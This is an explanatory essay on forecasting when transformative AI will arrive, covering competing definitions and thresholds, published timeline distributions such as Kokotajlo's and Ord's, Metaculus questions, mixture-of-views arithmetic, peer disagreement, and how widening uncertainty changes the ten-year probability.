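# Why broad uncertainty still gives transformative AI a substantial chance within a decade

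## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast of its arrival stated?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on a civilizational scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers and experienced forecasters have published estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines, that range from the next year or two to centuries away. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that, because informed people disagree so much, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. The ten-year probability is the share that falls within the next ten years, meaning the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036.

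A probability that transformative AI will arrive within a decade means little unless the forecaster says which event would count as arrival. Forecasters have several events in mind, and they often use the same name for more than one of them.

### The thresholds

Ord's threshold is the point where AI changes civilisation as a whole. He gives three illustrations: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its aims differed from those its makers intended), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this point because most plans for a career or a policy need to produce results before it. Other writers use "transformative AI" differently. The usages in the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* range from a modest reorganisation of industries, by which standard transformative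 AI is already here, to a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. One economic version requires AI to hold most of the world's full-time jobs or to account for more than half of all wages.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, so they may arrive at different times. A system that could do all office work but could not steer a robot would not meet some definitions of AGI, but it might still transform the economy.

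In their surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a demanding condition because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. A narrower milestone, AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, leaves out physical work. In 2023 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution of dates for reaching this narrower milestone.

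It seems an observer could check whether AI had reached the remote-jobs milestone, but not whether it had reached Ord's. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord also posted *Broad Timelines*, objected that his three illustrations differ a good deal from one another, and that people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over", or whether the jobless are unemployable or merely unemployed. Ord agreed that his definition is vague, but he had seen no crisp one that would serve his purpose, which is to estimate the deadline for solving alignment or pausing development. A forecaster who predicts when AI will automate 99% of remote jobs must also forecast how that date relates to the deadline. Much of the effort also goes into guessing how hard the last 1% of jobs will be, and some of those may stay with humans only because the law or a personal relationship requires a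 human. Another forum post, *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, argues that a forecast of the point of no return has to pass through forecasts of narrower events. Ord's definition suits planning, but nobody can score his forecast cleanly afterwards.

### How a stricter threshold moves the date

If an AI cannot cross one threshold without also crossing another, the stricter threshold is never more likely than the other to be crossed by a given date. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives an idea of how large the difference can be. The researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation rather than every task. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...* reports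 that the combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The median moved by 69 years, and the ten-year forecast also changes clearly. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 25% by the early 2030s, so the chance by the end of 2036 is somewhat above one in four. For full automation it is about one in ten.

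However, strictness cannot fully explain this gap. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. 80,000 Hours offers two explanations. The researchers may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for themselves, or they may not have thought carefully about the questions. If they did not think carefully, the wording alone moved their answer by decades, which is a reason to doubt the precision of both numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute, combined published timelines into weighted averages but warned that these needed "an extra pinch of salt" because the forecasts did not all concern the same thing.

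### Has AGI already arrived?

By 2026 people disagreed so much about the definition of AGI that some thought it had already arrived. In a February comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the data scientist and philosopher David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued that current large language models already constitute AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for competence within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either. Nor do they require a body or a humanlike mind, which they consider accidents of biology. They sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: conversation good enough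 to pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person; expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They say frontier models have reached the first two.

This argument depends largely on what the models are compared with. Today's models do well against one ordinary person, but a critic who compares them with everything people can do collectively may accept all the evidence and still reject the conclusion. Ord would set the bar "a bit higher" than the four scholars do, though he grants that the matter is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which has a clear outline from the valley but no edge for hikers walking into it.

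The forum post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) warned of a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within the year. One reader replied that the chance of anyone building it before the end of 2035 was much less than 1 in 10,000. The scholars, the post and this reader therefore put the probability of AGI by the mid-2030s at 100%, over 10% and nearly zero, respectively. They disagree about both the evidence and what "AGI" means. AGI in the San Diego sense can exist while the world stays much the same, so even certainty about its arrival would not tell us how likely transformative AI is.

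### Reading a distribution

A careful timeline is most usefully stated as a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by each date. Plotted over time, this probability forms a curve that starts near zero and rises. The ten-year probability is the height of the curve at the end of 2036. The median is the date when the curve reaches 50%, so arrival is as likely before it as after it. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates when the curve reaches 10% and 90%, and the span between them is an 80% interval. The most likely year, or mode, is the one in which the curve rises most.

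Timelines are nearly always right-skewed, with an early peak and a long tail of late dates, because AI that does not yet exist cannot arrive before today but could be delayed indefinitely. The median therefore falls after the most likely year.

Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI soon, has published his distribution in unusual detail. It forecasts the arrival of an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", a stricter standard than the San Diego scholars apply. As Ord reported it in March 2026, the most likely year was 2028, the median was 2030 and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, the probability was 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. That makes the cumulative probability 63% by the end of the next term and 76% by the end of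 the one after.

| Date | Chance that the AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| During 2027 (10th percentile) | 10% |
| End of 2028 (most likely year) | 27% |
| During 2030 (median) | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| After 2050 (90th percentile) | 90% |

2028 is the most likely single year in Kokotajlo's forecast, but its probability is at most 17%, because the cumulative curve is already at least 10% by the end of 2027 and reaches 27% by the end of 2028. Most of the probability falls after 2028, and between 2037 and the 90th percentile the curve rises by about one point a year or less. The forecast therefore implies about a three-in-four chance of such an AI by the end of 2036. Ord calls the event "transformative AI" when he divides its probability among presidential terms, but Kokotajlo's condition concerns a system's skill, and the effects on the world might come later.

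Giving only the median, 2030, leaves out almost all of this. A forecaster who was 90% sure that the AI would arrive between 2029 and 2031 could give the same median, but would have to put at least 90% on its arriving by 2036. The median also doesn't show how far the late dates extend. One commenter under *Broad Timelines* noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, runs from 2027 to 2195; the median could be the same if the interval ended in 2095. Ord imagines a policy maker who hears the whole distribution explained and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that conclusion is a fairer summary than "four years", even if it undersells the distribution, because most people would take "four years" to mean three to five.

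The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and several co-authors (2025), ran into this difficulty with its title. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, but the team kept the year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by another member of the team, described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which most naturally means that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. Many news outlets reported 2027 as a plain prediction. Forecasters could reduce this confusion by quoting three numbers (the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile) or five, as a commenter on Ord's essay proposed.

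Even a forecast given as a full distribution should state when it was made, because forecasters revise their estimates. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's own group, gives earlier dates than the version that Ord described. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update also moved the group's medians for the expert-level AI in the table about a year and a half earlier. In its next update, the group reported slightly shorter timelines again.

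### What do the Metaculus questions measure?

Many discussions of AGI dates lean on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. It runs two questions on the subject, each with written conditions that decide when the event has happened. The weaker one first appeared as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the site now speaks of a "weakly general" system. A single unified system must do four things:

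- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short sentences whose pronouns a reader can resolve only with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

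The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, assemble a model car, and score highly on a set of exam questions and a set of programming problems, according to a copy of the question on another forecasting site. In a 2026 list from Metaculus, its median forecast is about three years later than the weaker question's.

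*AI Risk timelines* takes its 10% figure from a combination of forecasts that includes these questions. In a comment on the post, a critic argued that the questions do not measure general ability at all. Apart from the Turing test, every item on the weaker list is a narrow task, and training a model on a few narrow tasks is far easier than building a general intelligence. A laboratory might do it for the publicity. The post's author answered that the questions require one unified system, which excludes a set of specialised parts combined. The critic replied that a neural network is already unified. Someone could train GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game, and get one set of weights that did all three and could explain its reasoning, with no new ability anywhere else. Nothing in the wording forbids this. The author conceded the point but noted that no one seemed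 to be doing it.

The critic is right about the wording, but the author's remark still has some force. A forecast concerns what developers will actually do, and if they reach these scores only with broadly capable models, the scores will track general ability well enough. The questions have more serious faults. 80,000 Hours judges the AGI definition too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too lax in leaving out long projects and new scientific insight. A system could therefore meet the conditions but be unable to do most remote jobs, or it could transform research but fail to build the car. Forecasters may also answer a question's title rather than its conditions, in which case their pooled date does not refer to any single event. These questions do not give a date for transformative AI, and the dates they do give could be too early or too late for it.

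The critic would prefer to forecast automated AI research directly, though that is no easier to define. Some Metaculus users say that current models already meet the terms of its question about AI systems that can design other AI systems, because a coding model can write a short script that trains a standard speech-recognition network from scratch. A different worry, raised in the post, is that a question about AI that matches the best company researchers at building AGI might resolve only after the point of no return.

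## How does the argument from broad uncertainty go?

No method settles when transformative AI will arrive, and people who have studied the question for years still give dates decades apart. One response is to say that no forecast for the next ten years means anything. Ord and others conclude instead that ignorance of this kind limits which probabilities a reasonable person can hold, and that it excludes very small ones as well as very large ones. Their reasoning runs as follows:

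1. No method of forecasting the arrival of transformative AI has earned enough authority to settle the question by itself.
2. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and their disagreement has outlasted years of discussion and new evidence.
3. A reasonable person should therefore divide belief among several views rather than adopt one of them whole.
4. Some of the credible views give arrival by the end of 2036 a high chance.
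5. The total chance therefore cannot be tiny, unless the person gives those views almost no weight.

No forecasting method is authoritative. Survey answers from AI researchers can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. Measured trends are steadier, but they give a date only if we know what level they have to reach. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord considered the best-known trend, the research organisation METR's measure of the length of task that AI systems can complete. Even if that trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI. AI systems have gone from weak to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, and there may be one more layer of ability left to master or ten.

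Experts still disagree about when AGI will arrive, although both short and long timelines have become shorter. Ord's Forethought essay cites an observation by Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, and a long one meant no sign of AGI within thirty. By February 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was saying that AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030, while many defenders of long timelines were talking about ten or twenty years. Opinion can also swing within months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video on why so many experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion turned again before he published it. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a forum post, describes two researchers who reached substantially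 different conclusions despite having access to the same evidence. One of them, Barnett, thought that large-scale training by trial and error might overcome the remaining limitations within years rather than decades.

### The arithmetic of a mixture

A forecaster who divides belief among several views ends up with a mixture, an average of their forecasts in which each counts in proportion to the trust placed in it. For three views the formula is:

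P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Each weight w is the probability that a particular view is the right one to rely on, and the weights add up to 1. Each p is the probability, under that view, that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036.

Suppose the three views give probabilities of 70%, 25% and 2%. With equal weights, the average is (70 + 25 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 32%. The figures are illustrative, though the first is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of 75%.

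The argument does not depend on equal weights. A view with 20% weight and a 70% forecast adds 0.2 × 70 = 14 percentage points to the total, and the other views cannot reduce that because no forecast can be negative. The total falls below 1% only if a person gives the 70% view a weight under about 1.4%, which means being over 98% sure that Kokotajlo and those who think like him are wrong. If every other view forecasts 2%, the total falls below 10% only if the 70% view has a weight under about 12%.

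The same arithmetic limits high forecasts. If the sceptical view gets a third of the weight, the total stays below about 67%, so Amodei's near-certainty fails the test as clearly as a sceptic's near-zero does. A person who suspects that all three views are wrong can add a fourth, "none of these", but must also give it a forecast. Even if that forecast is zero and its weight is a quarter, the total only falls from 32% to 24%. Different weights or ways of averaging can change the answer considerably, and they matter most when only one view gives a high forecast.

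The calculation is simple, so most of the dispute is over which forecasts count as "credible". Anyone can lower the total by denying that the high forecasts deserve any trust.

### Four versions of the claim

The argument has supported conclusions of very different strength. In an early version, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. By transformative AI he meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He held the 10% figure with moderate confidence, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the claim with 2036 as the deadline and acknowledged that the view was very contentious.

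Karnofsky rejects assigning a fairly high probability to something merely because our brains cannot reliably identify low ones. Parts of his post still read like that argument from ignorance, since he says both that there is no solid basis for estimating the likelihood of transformative AI within a decade and that he can find no solid justification for going below 10%.

He relied instead on an investigation in which three technical advisers, one of them Amodei, worked with three other young researchers to list the core problems that AI had not yet solved. It was not clear that the list was long, and nothing on it obviously required decades of trial and error. If the list had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower odds, Karnofsky could have settled on a much lower probability. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% chance or less of competing with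 ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

Outsiders could not check most of this. Karnofsky admitted that the advisers were close friends and not a representative sample, and that much of his evidence came from undocumented conversations. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that the headline number was only a lower bound, which made it an example of people in this community understating the chance in public.

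In 2021 Karnofsky changed his figure to "more than 10%" by 2036 and added about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He was now forecasting AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His essay *Forecasting transformative AI* addresses the reaction that such forecasts are too wild to believe. He suggests that people who react this way are usually relying on some simple way of looking at a claim that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good arguments that her startup will be the next Google, but there are perhaps millions of startups and almost none of them become Google. Her claim therefore has a low prior, the probability held before considering a given body of evidence, and her arguments have to overcome it.

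Karnofsky goes through several such priors for transformative AI. One starts from the point that most centuries cannot be the most important in history. If humanity's past and future together span between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, any one of them has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. He argues for the higher end of this range, but by his estimate that is still about a hundred times lower than the 15–30% he gives our own century. He tries to close the gap with signs that the present is unusual, such as AI research being less than a century old. The researcher Tom Davidson worked out a prior based only on the length and scale of AI research, which gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036, close to Karnofsky's own number. Karnofsky concedes that two centuries of world economic growth at a few percent a year make him especially sceptical that transformative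 AI will arrive by 2036.

The essay matters to the argument because an extremely low prior would be a good reason to give short timelines almost no weight, even if many clever people believed in them. Karnofsky argues that the simple priors are not low enough to justify that.

His companion piece, *AI Timelines*, lists the forecasts he drew on. A survey of AI researchers implied about a 20% chance by 2036, a method based on the cost of training a model the size of a human brain gave more than 10%, and Davidson's prior gave 8%. Their equal-weight average is about 13%, and none of them is near 70%. The rule for averaging has not changed since 2021, so much of the difference between that 13% and a mixture of 32% comes from which views people now consider worth including.

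Chappell, a philosopher, published the most modest version in January 2026 as *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. In the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he argues that superintelligence will arrive eventually and that we cannot be confident it is more than a decade away. He thinks reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years, and that a 1% chance of a technology humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research. Readers can therefore accept his conclusion even if they think Ord's forecast is far too high.

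Ord's own forecast is much higher than the other three. In March 2026 he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI as he defines it, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. If the probability rises evenly from the five-year mark to the median, it reaches about 45% by the end of 2036. In the July interview his median was still 2038. He said he could not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought it less likely.

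| Version | What arrives | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | at least 10% | 2036 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that automates the work behind scientific progress | more than 10% | 2036 |
| Chappell, January 2026 | superintelligence | at least 1% | early 2031 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | about 20% | early 2031 |
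| Ord, March 2026 | the same | 50% | 2038 |

### Ord's two reasons

Ord's first reason is that very smart and informed people disagree too much for a narrow range of dates to be reasonable. Someone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that any of their epistemic peers, people equally informed and equally good at judging the question, see things more clearly. But Ord says a peer sees things more clearly half the time. Many of the people who disagree also come from different fields, with evidence and tested rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to assess.

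Ord's second reason is that the individual experts' forecasts are already broad. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers more than two decades. In Epoch AI's collection of leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval spans at least 50 years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as readily as a human office worker, and he endorses a similarly wide curve. Ord notes that the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a good deal despite their very different medians. He thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

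The breadth of individual forecasts would matter even if the experts all agreed, because their shared forecast would still span decades. But a forecast can be broad and still put very little probability before 2036. To show that the ten-year chance is large, and not just above zero, the argument has to rely on disagreement among the experts, and in particular on the claim that those who expect transformative AI soon are peers of those who do not.

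### Who counts as a peer?

Philosophers often illustrate peer disagreement with two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic and looked at the same bill, each should become much less sure of the answer, although some philosophers hold that whoever calculated correctly may remain confident. Suppose instead that one of them gets $450, more than the whole table spent. The other can reasonably dismiss this answer, because its absurdity is good evidence of a mistake.

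Some sceptics consider AGI by 2036 very unlikely. One commenter on Chappell's post argued that any single decade has a chance of much less than 1% of producing superintelligence, and that current language models do not change this because they cannot assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack. Chappell replied that superintelligence is disproportionately likely in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. The commenter answered that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine also looked like very rapid progress in its time. Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what it could do, and the first general-purpose digital computer was still a century away.

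Chappell accepted the history but not the conclusion. He thought Lovelace should have considered continued rapid progress more likely in her time than in an arbitrary decade, but could still have been about 99% sure that it would soon hit an obstacle. The remaining 1% is all he claims. This defends Chappell's version of the argument against the sceptic, but it does little to defend Ord's, because a 1% chance in Lovelace's position is compatible with a 1% chance in ours.

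The same commenter also objected to deference itself, saying that we should judge smart people's arguments and not the people. Another commenter replied that our judgment of arguments is fallible too. If you know that you sometimes wrongly reject good arguments, you should assign some probability to having done so this time. I think the reply is correct, but it leaves open how much probability to assign, and it applies only to people whose judgment we have some reason to trust.

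Another critic in the thread pressed that last point. Almost all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, the critic said, and a non-expert who disagrees should be very humble. But many people have also spent years studying UFOs, and nobody thinks we should move towards their opinion. Over a billion people believe in Hinduism, including many more professors than believe in near-term AGI. The critic argued that AGI forecasters, unlike climate scientists, do not belong to an expert community with reliable methods, and pointed to the record of extreme beliefs in the online communities where short timelines are common. A defender answered that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all eminent AI researchers, are worried and belong to no such community. Near-term AGI also breaks no known law of nature, unlike supernatural claims.

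Karnofsky agrees with part of the criticism. In *AI Timelines* he says that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive, and he does not think AI researchers can fill the gap by themselves. He compares relying on them to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the picture but forecasting is different from building. He also thinks it is dangerous to wait for a mature field, because anyone who ignores every claim that lacks a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important one. That danger is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to act, but it does not show that the existing forecasters are reliable enough to deserve a large weight.

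The critic also called such forecasts unfalsifiable, because if transformative AI does not arrive in the next decade, people who gave it a 2%, 20% or 60% chance can all say they were right. This overstates the problem. The 2% forecast gave that outcome a 98% chance and the 60% forecast gave it 40%, so the outcome would favour the 2% forecast by about two and a half to one. One such result is weak evidence, but a series of them would be enough to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

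Counting opinions is also misleading when they depend on one another. Amodei was one of the advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 figure and is now a prominent forecaster of early arrival, so the two forecasts should not count as independent evidence. One forecaster who commented on the forum copy of Ord's Forethought essay gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. The forecaster keeps these numbers close to their view before deferring to anyone, to avoid "deference cascades", in which people defer to opinions that others adopted by deferring. Taking other experts into account makes the distribution only a bit wider and the median correspondingly later, and it also raises the chance of very short timelines. The forecaster had already talked to a wide range of people, so the numbers already reflected some of their disagreement.

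Someone who recognises no peers on this question has to discount long timelines as well as short ones, which leaves only a prior. A commenter defending Chappell calculated one by assuming a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years, spread equally across the decades. That gives the next decade 2.5%, which the commenter cut fivefold to 0.5% to allow for doubts about the near term. Davidson's more careful prior gives 8% by 2036. Ord's forecast for the same date is several times higher than either, and the difference has to come from evidence about AI or from trust in the people who have studied it.

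## Does wider uncertainty raise or lower the chance of arrival within ten years?

Ord asks people to spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Widening a forecast can raise or lower the probability that transformative AI arrives within ten years, depending on which feature of the forecast stays fixed while the rest spreads out.

### Widening around a fixed median

A lognormal curve is a convenient model of a timeline. It is right-skewed, but it becomes a symmetrical bell when plotted against the logarithm of the waiting time. The median, m, and the width, σ (sigma), define it completely. Because σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the waiting time, each standard deviation multiplies or divides the median by a fixed factor instead of adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. At σ = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so one standard deviation either side of a 30-year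 median reaches from 11 to 82 years.

The chance of arrival within ten years is:

P = Φ(ln(10/m) ÷ σ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its centre. With a median of 30 years and σ = 1, the ten-year mark lies about 1.1 standard deviations below the median, because ln(10/30) is about −1.1. About 14% of a bell curve lies below that point, and that share is the chance of arrival within ten years.

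| Width | 30-year median: 80% interval | Chance within ten years | 5-year median: 80% interval | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 16 to 57 years | 1% | 2.6 to 9.5 years | 92% |
| σ = 1 | 8 to 108 years | 14% | 1.4 to 18 years | 76% |
| σ = 1.5 | 4 to 205 years | 23% | 0.7 to 34 years | 68% |

Wider uncertainty raises the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years if the forecast's median is more than ten years away, because it moves some probability into that window. If the median is less than ten years away, widening moves some probability out of the window and lowers the chance. This holds for any forecast, lognormal or not, whose median stays fixed while all its other percentiles move away from it.

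Widening of this kind has a limit, because half the probability always lies on each side of the median. Someone with a 30-year median can approach a 50% chance of arrival within ten years by becoming less certain, but can never exceed it. The width matters much less when the median is only slightly more than ten years away. Ord's median of 2038 is about twelve years away, and a lognormal with that median gives a 36%, 43% or 45% chance at the three widths.

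Under the formula, a sceptic who becomes less certain needs a more distant median to keep the ten-year probability very small. A sceptic with a median of 100 years gets about 1% at σ = 1, which corresponds to an 80% interval from 28 to 360 years. At σ = 1.5 the chance rises to about 6%, and the median would have to exceed 300 years to bring it back to 1%.

Real forecasts are reasonably close to the middle row. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the computing power of brains and machines. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A lognormal starting in 2020 with the same median and σ = 1 gives 14% by 2031 and 82% by 2100, so it puts only slightly more probability on early arrival than her report did.

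### Holding something else fixed

An uncertain forecaster doesn't have to hold the median fixed. The same three widths give very different chances of arrival within ten years if the forecaster fixes the average date, the most likely date or the earliest plausible date.

| What stays fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at 30 years | 1% | 14% | 23% |
| Average at 30 years | 3% | 27% | 51% |
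| Most likely date at 30 years | 0.3% | 2% | 1% |
| 10th percentile at 5 years | 54% | 28% | 21% |

Wider uncertainty raises the chance of arrival within ten years if the average arrival time is held at 30 years. A few very late dates pull up the average of a right-skewed forecast, so as the late tail grows, most of the probability must move earlier to keep the average fixed. At a width of σ = 1.5, the median is under ten years. If the most likely date is held at 30 years instead, the median moves later as the width grows, reaching 285 years at σ = 1.5, and hardly any probability falls within the decade at any width.

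The last row describes someone who gives a 10% chance of arrival within five years and responds to doubt by imagining more ways progress could stall. This stretches only the late side of the forecast, so the median moves from 9 years to 34 and the chance of arrival within ten years falls by more than half.

Telling a forecaster to be less certain is not enough without specifying which part of the forecast to hold fixed. People often make that choice without noticing. Someone who thinks "about 2050, give or take" keeps the central date fixed, while someone who thinks "not before 2031, but who knows after that" keeps the earliest date fixed, though both might describe themselves as very uncertain.

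### What does a person who knows nothing believe?

One way to avoid the choice would be to start from complete ignorance and see what it implies. The traditional tool is the principle of indifference, under which a person with no relevant evidence assigns equal probability to every possible outcome. This works well for a coin, where heads and tails differ only in their labels, so each gets one half.

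When the uncertainty is about dates, the answer depends on how far ahead the possible dates extend. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100 years, the chance that it arrives within ten is 10%, but if the range is 1,000 years, the chance is 1%. Probability can't be spread evenly over all future years, because each of infinitely many years would have to get zero. An even spread therefore needs a last year, and a person who knows nothing about when AI will arrive has no reason to choose one year over another.

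The answer also depends on the scale used for time. Suppose someone doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the wait, and so gives equal probability to 1–10 years, 10–100 years and 100–1,000 years. This is a uniform distribution over the logarithm of time, and it gives a 33% chance of arrival within ten years. Moving the far end from 1,000 years to 10,000 lowers the chance to 25%, and moving it to 100 years raises the chance to 50%.

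The wine/water paradox shows that the same problem arises even over short, finite ranges. A glass of wine and water is between one quarter and three quarters wine, so the ratio of wine to water is between ⅓ and 3. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the chance that the glass holds at most twice as much wine as water is 62.5%. But the ratio of water to wine is also between ⅓ and 3, and it is just as reasonable to treat every value of that ratio as equally likely. The chance of the same event is then 93.75%, because making all values of a quantity equally likely does not make all values of its reciprocal equally likely.

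Forecasters with the same range and the same lack of evidence can reach very different probabilities, depending on which quantity they treat as evenly distributed. Suppose the remaining work will take between 5 and 100 years at a steady pace, and nothing more is known. Giving every duration equal probability yields a 5% chance that the work finishes within ten years. Giving equal probability to every speed, measured as the share of the work completed each year, yields 53%, because durations of 5 to 10 years cover just over half of the range of speeds. Equal probability on a logarithmic scale yields 23%.

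The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to defend the principle of indifference by looking for symmetries. He argued that two people who face the same problem under different labels should assign the same probabilities. This works for shuffled cards, because swapping their positions changes nothing that anyone knows, but it fails for years, because 2030 and 2930 differ in ways that matter a great deal to the forecast. A better symmetry is that the forecast should not depend on whether we measure time in years or centuries. That requirement leads to the logarithmic scale, but the total probability is again infinite unless we cut the range off at both ends. The cut-offs then determine the probability of arrival within ten years, and we have just seen how much they can change it.

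Ignorance alone can give transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years as easily as a 33% chance, so not knowing when it will arrive does not rule out a small chance. This objection is weaker against Ord, who starts from the forecasts of particular people. It does not apply to priors based on a record of events, such as Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. Both approaches need evidence, though Ord's is largely evidence about whom to trust.

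### Does humility mean later dates?

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the question in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), much of which is an imagined argument with Open Philanthropy about Cotra's report. Near the end, a character named Chris Humbali claims that a person who might be wrong about AGI should move towards later dates. Yudkowsky, who appears as himself, has shorter timelines than the report, and Humbali tells him that any doubt he has should pull him towards its median of about 2050.

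Humbali bases the claim on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. A forecast that gives equal probability to each of 100 years has an entropy of 6.6 bits, and one that spreads it equally over 1,000 years has about 10. People who expect AGI soon put more probability on each of the coming years, so their forecasts have low entropy. Humbali concludes that, because they might be wrong, they should move to a forecast with higher entropy and hence a later median.

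Yudkowsky asks Humbali to consider a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now. Someone might reach it by noting that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and guessing that it will need about as long again. This forecast has much higher entropy than Humbali's, but it tends to imply 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. Humbali admits that he would call anyone with that much confidence overconfident. The 99% figure is about right, since a constant annual chance with that median gives AGI a 1.4% chance of arriving within 1,000 years. The chance within ten years is about 1 in 7,000.

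In the example, spreading the forecast evenly over 1,000 years instead of 100 increases uncertainty about the year of arrival but greatly reduces uncertainty about whether arrival happens within ten years. Uncertainty on that yes-or-no question is greatest at 50%, where entropy is one bit. The 100-year spread gives 10%, or 0.47 bits, and the 1,000-year spread gives 1%, or 0.08 bits. Which forecast has more entropy about the year also depends on the time scale, as indifference did, because a forecast that looks evenly spread over years looks heavily concentrated on late dates when we measure time logarithmically.

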